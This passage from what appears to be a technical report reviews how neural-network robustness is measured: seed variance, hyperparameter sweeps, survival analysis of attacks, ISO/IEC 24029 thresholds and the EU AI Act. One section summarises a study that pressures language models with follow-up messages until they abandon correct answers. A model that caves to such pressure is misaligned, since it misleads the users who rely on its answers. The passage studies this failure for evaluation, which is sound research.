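Still, changing the random seed can reverse the ranking of two methods. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, which are meant to make open-weight models resist harmful retraining. After 20 epochs of attack with the first seed, RepNoise had a harmfulness score of 15.7 and BECON had 27.5 (lower is better). With two other seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9, while BECON scored 24.6 both times.

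Suppose the standard deviation between seeds is 5 points for each of two methods. With three seeds per method, the averages must be about 11 points apart for a standard t-test to detect a difference at 95% confidence. With ten seeds per method, a difference of 4.7 points is enough.

### Designing a sweep

A sweep trains and tests a model under many combinations of settings. Testers mostly use one of three designs:

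- Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values. Five settings with five values each already take 3,125 training runs.
- Random search draws the combinations at random. With 25 runs and two settings, it tries 25 values of each, while a five-by-five grid tries only five.
- Guided search uses earlier results to choose the next combination. The Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), for example, fits one distribution to the best settings so far and another to the rest, then tries settings that are much more probable under the first.

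Guided search usually finds good settings sooner. It is less suitable for measuring a setting's effect because it tries few combinations that look bad.

Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, varied the radius of the attacks used in adversarial training and the share of training images replaced with adversarial examples. They tried 50 combinations on handwritten digits and 50 on photographs of house numbers, training a network ten times with each. For house numbers, robustness had several peaks and valleys, and the best settings differed between the two data sets. Robustness rose with both settings up to a point and then fell sharply, probably because the networks were too small to learn from such strong attacks.

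Duesterwald and colleagues then compared search methods. TPE was generally the most efficient, though random search did better with very few runs, and all three methods came close to their best results after about 50 runs. On house numbers, the most robust network found by a 50-run grid search had 40.0% robust accuracy and 70.9% clean accuracy. When they allowed a loss of at most 14 points of clean accuracy, the search found a network with 38.3% robust accuracy and 85.6% clean accuracy, a gain of almost 15 points in clean accuracy for a loss of less than two in robust accuracy.

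Ordinary training settings also affect robustness. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that a slightly different weight decay, a setting that keeps the network's weights small, could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%. The paper also cites evidence that most proposed improvements to adversarial training helped less than stopping training earlier. A new method can therefore appear to work because its developers used better settings than their rivals did.

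In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) varied four settings of ordinary training: learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights), weight decay, momentum and batch size. They changed one setting at a time, which requires fewer training runs but misses interactions. They tested the networks with two attacks that don't need access to the network's internals. A transfer attack computes adversarial examples on other networks, which may also fool the target. Square Attack queries the target itself, here up to 500 times per image. The table gives the results for a single ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

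| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 0% | 26% |

The best learning rate depends on the attack. Zimmer and Karame attribute this to a low rate producing a less smooth network. Its gradients differ from those of the attacker's networks, so adversarial examples made on those networks tend to fail against it, but an attacker who can query it directly can fool it with smaller perturbations.

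A guided search over 100 combinations found a single network with 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under Square Attack. Adversarial training reached 69% and 68% under the same two attacks. Zimmer and Karame did not test attacks that use the network's own gradients, under which ordinarily trained networks score close to zero.

### Time to failure

Robust accuracy measures whether attacks succeed but not how long they take. Charles Meyers and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden account for this time using survival analysis, which models the time until an event, such as a patient's death or the failure of a machine part. In their studies, the time to failure T is the time an attack needs to make the model misclassify an image.

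The hazard h(t) is the rate of failure at time t among images that have not failed yet. The survival function S(t) is the probability of lasting at least until t:

S(t) = P(T ≥ t) = exp( −∫ h(u) du ), integrated from 0 to t

With a constant hazard of 0.5 per second, 37% of images survive two seconds of attack. If an attack stops after two seconds without succeeding, T is known only to exceed two seconds. Survival analysis can use such incomplete ("censored") observations instead of discarding them or counting them as permanent successes.

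An accelerated failure time (AFT) model assumes that each hyper-parameter stretches or shrinks the time to failure by a constant factor:

S(t) = S₀( t / φ ), with φ = exp( θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … )

S₀ is a baseline survival function, often from the Weibull family. The x values are the settings, such as the number of layers, and each θ is the effect of one setting. Fitting the model finds the θ values that make the observed times most probable. If the θ for layers were 0.002, 100 extra layers would multiply all survival times by e^0.2, or about 1.22, with the other settings unchanged.

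### The Umeå studies

Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024), in *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, ran a grid search on handwritten digits and two sets of small photographs. They varied the depth of the ResNet (18 to 152 layers), the learning rate and the number of epochs (10 to 100). They combined these settings with four simple defences, such as adding noise to the training images or reducing the bit depth, and six attacks, including the fast gradient method and ten-step PGD. They attacked 100 images in each test.

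The Weibull model fitted well on CIFAR-10. On held-out data, it correctly predicted which of two cases would fail first 92% of the time (a concordance of 0.92), and its predicted failure probabilities were off by two percentage points on average.

Deeper networks survived longer, but Meyers and colleagues attribute most of the gain to slower inference, meaning that these networks take longer to process each image. If an attack takes ten steps, and each step takes 2 milliseconds on a shallow network and 6 on a deep one, the deep network survives three times as long even though the attacker needs the same number of steps. Networks trained for more epochs tended to fail sooner, and no defence was consistently better than having none.

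They also define a ratio called the TRASH score:

TRASH = training time per image / expected survival time per image

If training takes 20 milliseconds per image and a successful attack takes 5, the score is 4. Meyers and colleagues consider a model "broken" if the score is well above 1, because attacking it takes less time than training it. ResNet-18 tended to have better scores than the deeper networks, and every configuration did very badly against the fast gradient method and PGD.

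The TRASH score has a serious weakness as a measure of robustness because it penalises any defence that slows training. Adversarial training, for example, greatly improved accuracy under attack in PRBench but took ten times as long per pass. Its TRASH score would be worse than ordinary training's unless attacks also took more than ten times as long. Meyers and colleagues left adversarial training out of their experiments because it takes longer to run.

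In *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) used guided search instead, with 1,000 trials for each data set on three types of graphics card. They kept one network architecture and one attack, the fast gradient method, and varied the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. The fitted models had a concordance of 0.83 on held-out data and an average error of about one percentage point. Inference time affected survival about as strongly as perturbation size did, while the number of epochs and batch size had no noticeable effect.

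The attack reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing on all three data sets, so there was hardly any robustness left for the number of epochs or the batch size to change. This result therefore doesn't show that these settings are unimportant for robustness.

The study also reports that the random seed had no effect, which seems to contradict Le and Cao. But it models the seed with a single coefficient, which can only detect a trend from low-numbered to high-numbered seeds and would be near zero even if the seeds gave very different results.

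### Hardware and the choice of attack

One objection to survival time is that it depends on the attacker's hardware and choice of attack. Meyers and colleagues assume that attacker and developer have similar hardware. In the second study, they found that the graphics card changed survival time by about 20% in either direction. This effect is small, but they compared only three cards, and an attacker with a copy of the network can run it on many fast cards at once.

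They call the choice of attacks "highly contextual" and acknowledge that none of their attacks is as fast as possible, so the true survival times are probably shorter. They calculated the time per image by dividing the time for a batch by the number of images, which they acknowledge is unrealistic because some images are easier to attack than others. For an attack with a fixed number of steps, the measured time then depends mostly on the speed of the network, so the strong effect of inference time is partly a result of this way of measuring time.

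One solution is to measure survival in runs of the network instead of seconds. Being slow would then not increase a network's measured survival, and results from different computers would be comparable.

The distinction also matters for *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes both studies. The thesis concludes that low-cost, low-precision hardware can improve adversarial robustness without loss of accuracy. Its evidence is that survival time was about 20% longer on the cheapest card. But accuracy under attack hardly differed between the cards, so the cheapest card probably made attacks slower rather than less successful.

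Meyers and colleagues also argue that survival analysis could replace tests with millions of images, because its precision comes from exact timing. This is doubtful for very rare failures, because an average error of one percentage point is 10,000 times a permitted failure rate of one in a million.

### Survival analysis of conversations

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) apply the same statistics to language models and measure time in conversation turns, which don't depend on hardware. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 700 questions from 39 subjects. When a model answered correctly, they sent up to eight follow-up messages to try to make it change its answer, for example by appealing to experts or feigning agreement. They counted the first wrong answer as the failure and censored conversations without one after the eighth message. The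 data contain 36,951 turns.

With separate turns, the hazard is simply the probability of failing at turn t after surviving all earlier ones, and

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(t))

With a hazard of 10% per turn, 43% of conversations have no failure after eight turns. Two models can have the same total number of failures but different hazards if one fails earlier than the other.

Li and colleagues compared AFT models with Cox models, which assume that each factor multiplies the hazard instead of scaling the time to failure. The best AFT models had a concordance of 0.874 on held-out conversations, compared with 0.868 for the better Cox model. A sudden change of topic between two messages greatly increased the risk of failure.

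The AFT models also had much lower Brier scores (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities), at about 0.18 against 0.34 for the Cox models. This comparison is less convincing because always predicting 50% would score 0.25, better than the Cox models, which suggests a problem in how their predictions were computed. One AFT model also scored exactly 0.000 at the eighth turn, which is implausibly low.

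The paper's finding that a large total change of topic over a conversation protects the model is also doubtful. Longer conversations have more time to accumulate such changes, and elsewhere the paper describes the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change as failing early.

The fitted model may still be useful as a warning system. In a test on 140 recorded conversations, it raised an alarm in advance in 76% of the 88 that failed, typically two turns ahead. It also raised an alarm in 19% of the 52 that did not fail. Li and colleagues haven't tested whether acting on such alarms prevents failures.

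### The selection trap

Picking the best result from a hyper-parameter sweep can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a tester tries 20 settings that all have a true failure rate of 50% under attack, and tests each on the same 1,000 images. Each measured failure rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the results are independent, the lowest of the 20 will on average be 1.87 standard errors below the true rate, or about 47%.

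| Settings tried | Average advantage of the best one by chance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 5.1 points |

In practice the advantage is usually smaller, because networks tested on the same images tend to fail on the same ones. If the results of the 20 settings have a correlation of 0.5, the advantage falls from 3.0 points to 2.1.

The network that Zimmer and Karame's guided search selected scored 43 points higher under the transfer attack than the average of their earlier runs, far more than chance could explain. Under Square Attack it scored only two points higher, and luck could explain that gain if they selected and scored the network on the same 1,000 images.

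The remedy is to choose the setting on one set of images and report its failure rate on another that wasn't used to choose it. Any luck that made the setting look good on the first set doesn't affect the second, so the new estimate is right on average. If the tester dislikes the result and tries more settings, the second set has influenced the choice, and the final estimate needs a third set.

Testing on new images does not correct for a weak attack. If one of the 20 networks masks its gradients, PGD will fail against it on old and new images alike, and the network will rank first in the sweep without being robust. Duesterwald and colleagues tuned and tested on separate images but used PGD for both, as well as for training, so they could have missed such a network. The final test should therefore also include attacks that the search did not use, such as AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on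 the chosen network.

The same reasoning applies to choosing the best seed, a practice Le and Cao call unsound. They compared each network's results on one half of the 100 images with its results on the other half. For handwritten digits the correlation was at least 0.966, so the differences between seeds were real, and a developer could reasonably pick the best one and confirm it on fresh images. For networks that detect frost in photographs of Mars, the correlation was as low as 0.311 at one radius. The standard deviation between seeds at that radius was 5.9 points, and with only 100 images, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 4.9 points, so the seed that scored best may have been hardly better than the rest.

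## How are estimates checked against thresholds set in advance?

Before a test, someone has to state the highest failure rate they will accept, because an estimated rate alone doesn't show whether a model is robust enough. If a developer measures a failure rate of 1.4% and then announces a limit of 1.5%, the model is certain to pass. If developers always set the limit just above the measured rate, the true rate would also exceed the limit almost half of the time, because the measured rate is often too low.

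Even if no limit on the failure rate was set in advance, a tester can compute a 95% upper bound after the test and report it honestly. But the bound doesn't show whether the failure rate is acceptable, and a developer who decides this after seeing the result has a strong reason to say that it is. For the same reason, it is better if a customer or regulator sets the limit, or at least approves it.

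### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC cover the robustness of neural networks in a series with three parts. In part 1, an overview without binding requirements, ISO/IEC (2021) describes a typical assessment in six steps:

1. State the goals, the metrics and the criteria for the decision.
2. Plan the tests and write a protocol.
3. Run the tests.
4. Analyse the outcome with the metrics from step 1.
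5. Interpret the results.
6. Decide whether the model meets the criteria. If it doesn't, return to an earlier step.

The criteria are set before testing starts, and other stakeholders can approve them in advance. The last step weakens this safeguard because it lets the developer modify the metrics after a failure. Changing a metric is reasonable if the test was faulty, but the new metric needs new test data, because otherwise the developer has in effect chosen the criterion after seeing the results.

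Part 2 covers formal methods, which ISO/IEC (2023) describes as yielding a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. It includes four properties that also appear in part 3. Stability means the output doesn't change under a perturbation, and sensitivity limits how much it may change. Relevance concerns which parts of the input influence the output. Reachability applies to systems that act over time and concerns, for example, whether a car steered by a network can end up in the wrong lane.

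Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, dated December 2025, so the requirements below may change. ISO/IEC closed the vote on it on 28 April 2026 and lists it in its catalogue as under development.

### Three tests with a threshold

In the draft, ISO/IEC describes three tests that end in a decision. The first limits the drop in performance:

performance in normal conditions − performance in disturbed conditions < limit

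The second applies a known disturbance to many inputs, checks each output against a stated expectation, and limits the share of failures:

failed tests / all tests < limit

The third limits the probability that a random perturbation violates the property:

P( violation ) < critical probability

The draft cites the splitting methods of Webb and colleagues and of Tit and colleagues for this last test. In all three cases, the developer must set the threshold before the assessment, taking into account the task, the conditions of use and existing good practice.

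The draft also includes two measures that testers should use only to compare models. One estimates the smallest perturbation that changes the output, as CLEVER does. The other measures the curvature of the surface formed by a network's outputs, on the theory that networks with simpler surfaces are more robust. Limiting both measures to comparisons is sensible, because nobody knows what curvature is low enough for a car, and CLEVER's estimate can be far too optimistic.

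The performance-drop test favours models that have low accuracy to begin with. If the limit is three percentage points, a model that falls from 60% accuracy on dry days to 59% in rain passes, while one that falls from 99% to 95% fails. The test therefore needs a minimum accuracy as well as a limit on the drop.

The result also depends on how the tester collects the data. ISO/IEC distinguishes between paired inputs and separate collections. Paired inputs differ only in the disturbance, such as the same sign photographed dry and in rain. Separate collections are easier to obtain, but if the rainy one contains more worn signs, the wear will cause part of the drop in performance.

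### A road-sign classifier that passes two tests out of three

Suppose a manufacturer sets three limits before testing a road-sign classifier and gets these results.

| Test | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy from dry to rainy photographs | below 3 points | 97.0% to 95.2%, a drop of 1.8 points | pass |
| Share of labels that change when the photograph is tilted by up to 5 degrees | below 1% | 31 of 5,000, or 0.62% | pass |
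| Probability that random sensor noise changes the label, for each of 50 reference photographs | below 1 in a million | below the limit for 47 photographs, up to 2 in 100,000 for the other three | fail |

Both passes still hold when the manufacturer allows for sampling error. With 4,000 photographs in each condition, the 95% upper bound on the drop is about 2.5 points. The tilt test had 31 failures in 5,000 trials, and the earlier acceptance table allows up to 38. In the noise test, the worst photograph is at 20 times the limit, which is too far above it to be explained by the sampling error of a splitting method.

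The developer may claim that accuracy falls by less than three points in rain like that in the photographs, and that tilting by up to five degrees changes fewer than 1% of labels. When the classifier passes the test for a property, the draft's rules count it as robust "along that property". Because it failed the sensor noise test, the developer may not call it robust to sensor noise or simply "robust", and should report that failure along with the other two results. The results don't support claims about snow or about attacks that use stickers.

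The developer also may not raise the third limit to 1 in 10,000 and declare a pass. It could instead retrain the network and repeat all three tests, since retraining for noise can make a network worse at something else. If the old photographs guided the retraining, the repeated tests need new ones. The developer could also restrict the product to cameras with less noise and test it again under that condition.

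Even three passes would not complete the assessment, because the ISO/IEC draft also requires tests of "meaningful combinations", such as tilted signs in the rain. The number of possible combinations grows from four with three disturbances to more than a thousand with ten. The draft leaves the developer to decide which are meaningful.

### Testing over the life of a system

A model that passes at launch can fail later, when the hardware or the surroundings change. ISO/IEC therefore asks for something at every stage.

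| Stage | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Inception | Describe the intended use and the likely disturbances, then set and justify the thresholds |
| Design and development | Describe the data, and add thresholds for newly discovered risks |
| Verification and validation | Test each disturbance alone and in combination against its threshold |
| Deployment | Check whether new hardware or lower numerical precision breaks a threshold |
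| Operation and monitoring | Regularly collect data from actual use and test against the same thresholds |
| Re-evaluation | Repeat the original tests, and record how the model and its surroundings have changed |
| Retirement | Make a final assessment for the designers of the next system |

If a network continues to learn after deployment, the developer has to test each update on both the new data and the old. Otherwise an update that improves driving on snow could make the model worse on dry roads without anyone noticing.

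A developer who sets no threshold at inception must set one during development, after measuring a baseline. This may be the only practical way for a new task, but a threshold set this way tends to reflect what the model can do rather than what its users need.

How often to re-test depends on the risk, so there is no fixed interval. Small monthly samples cause many false alarms. Suppose the true failure rate in the tilt test is 0.5%, half the 1% limit, and the manufacturer tests 200 new photographs a month. Two failures are enough to reach the limit, and at least two occur in 26% of months. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 97%. Larger samples make false alarms rare. They take little extra work for the tilt test, which needs no labels, but for the rain test someone has to label the new photographs.

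### Weak points of the draft

The ISO/IEC standard gives no numerical thresholds. A general standard could hardly set them, because an app that sorts photos can tolerate far more errors than a car can. But two manufacturers could choose limits that differ by a factor of 100 and both say they followed the standard. The documents that justify the limits are therefore as important to a buyer as the test results.

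A more serious problem is that the decision rules compare the measured value with the threshold without requiring a confidence bound or a minimum number of tests. A model with a true failure rate of 2% has a 55% chance of no failures in 30 tests. Its measured rate would then be 0%, so it would meet a limit of 1%. The draft could easily fix this by requiring the upper confidence bound on the failure rate to be below the limit.

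The draft has very little on attacks. It recommends measuring the misclassification rate at a fixed maximum perturbation, and names FGSM and PGD as ways to create the perturbations. It doesn't mention adaptive attacks or gradient masking. A developer who used only FGSM could therefore approve a network like the one described earlier, which was trained on FGSM examples and had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

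ISO/IEC also treats low output entropy as a sign of robustness. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible labels:

H = −[ p(1) · log₂ p(1) + p(2) · log₂ p(2) + … ]

A model that gives a sign a 60% probability of being a "20" and a 40% probability of being a "70" has an entropy of 0.97 bits. One that gives "70" a probability of 99.9% has an entropy of about 0.01 bits. If the sign is a "20", the first model is right and the second is badly wrong, yet the second looks more robust because its entropy is lower. Levy and Katz take nearly the opposite approach in RoMA, which counts only confident errors as failures.

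The same objection applies to Monte Carlo dropout, another method in the draft. It runs the network many times with different units switched off at random and treats similar answers as a sign of robustness, but a network can give the same wrong answer every time. Both measures could still be useful as warnings if the tester first checks that the model is less certain when it is wrong.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

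ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, but Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The article sets no numerical limits. Article 15(2) deals with benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) relates the legal terms to machine learning research to help inform these benchmarks and methods.

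The Act and ISO/IEC differ on what counts as robustness. Article 15 places errors, faults and inconsistencies under robustness, but adversarial examples and poisoned training data under cybersecurity. The European standards follow the same division. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft cybersecurity standard that covers both kinds of attack. A developer who meets only the future robustness standard may therefore have tested only for accidental disturbances.

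The Act presumes that a system complies with a requirement if it conforms to the harmonised standard for that requirement, meaning one whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The EU published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest are still in development, so a system that passes the tests in the ISO/IEC draft is not presumed to comply with Article 15.

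The standard on robustness is at an early stage. Robustness was originally covered in a joint draft with accuracy. The comment period for that draft is listed as ending on 6 January 2026 in *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a page from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). Robustness has since become a separate part, and the start of that project is listed as 4 August 2026 in *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page from the German standards institute (DIN).

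To save time, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided in 2025 to skip the final vote on a standard if the preceding consultation is positive. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the consultation will then go into the next version. The first version may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. In the meantime, the *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish agency for AI supervision, offers advice that isn't legally binding.

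The delay in the standards also changed the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives it as one reason for amending the Act. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment
- 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I

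Some products in Annex I are exempt from most of the high-risk rules, and the requirements are meant to apply to them through the laws for their own sector. Cars have been in this group from the start, so Article 15 doesn't apply directly to a car's road-sign reader. The Omnibus also moved machinery into the group, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* now requires the Commission to add the high-risk requirements to the machinery rules.

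*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that the planned European standards are too general, because robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it operates. It proposes standards in several layers to account for this context. These would also make it easier to set thresholds, since a standard for road-sign readers could state an acceptable failure rate in rain, which a standard for all AI systems can't do.

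### The aviation target

Levy and Katz cite official aviation guidance that catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", meaning that their probability should not exceed one in a billion per hour of operation. They present RoMA as a step towards certifying neural networks in a similar way, but the comparison is strained for several reasons.

The aviation target is a rate per hour, but robustness tests measure failures per input. A camera that takes 30 images per second produces 108,000 an hour. A classifier that fails on one image in a billion would fail about once in 9,300 hours, roughly 100,000 times as often as the target allows.

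The aviation target also applies to a dangerous condition of the aircraft, not to each part. Levy and Katz's own example is the jet engine, which occasionally fails. Manufacturers calculate the engine's average time between failures and use it in a safety analysis of the whole system. Backup systems make a catastrophe much less likely than the failure of one part. If two independent systems each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours.

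Backups help much less with neural networks, because they tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second network fails in 40% of the hours in which the first does, both fail in four hours out of a million, 4,000 times the aviation target.

Direct testing can't confirm such a low rate before a product goes on sale, because by the rule of three it would take about three billion hours without a failure. A million cars driving one hour a day would need more than eight years to reach that total, and nobody could change the software during that time. Levy and Katz also assume that perturbations are random, so their figures would not cover perturbations chosen by an attacker.

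What developers can usefully borrow from aviation is the practice of starting from the harm and working backwards to a limit for each part. Suppose a manufacturer accepts one serious accident in ten million hours from misread speed limits. A car passes 20 such signs an hour, and one misreading in 1,000 leads to a serious accident. The highest acceptable failure rate per sign is then

10⁻⁷ / (20 × 10⁻³) = 5 × 10⁻⁶

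or one sign in 200,000. The classifier in the earlier example misreads 3% of single photographs on a dry day, which is 6,000 times as many. The car would have to combine many images of each sign and perhaps check the result against a map, and the manufacturer would have to apply the limit to that whole process instead of to single photographs.
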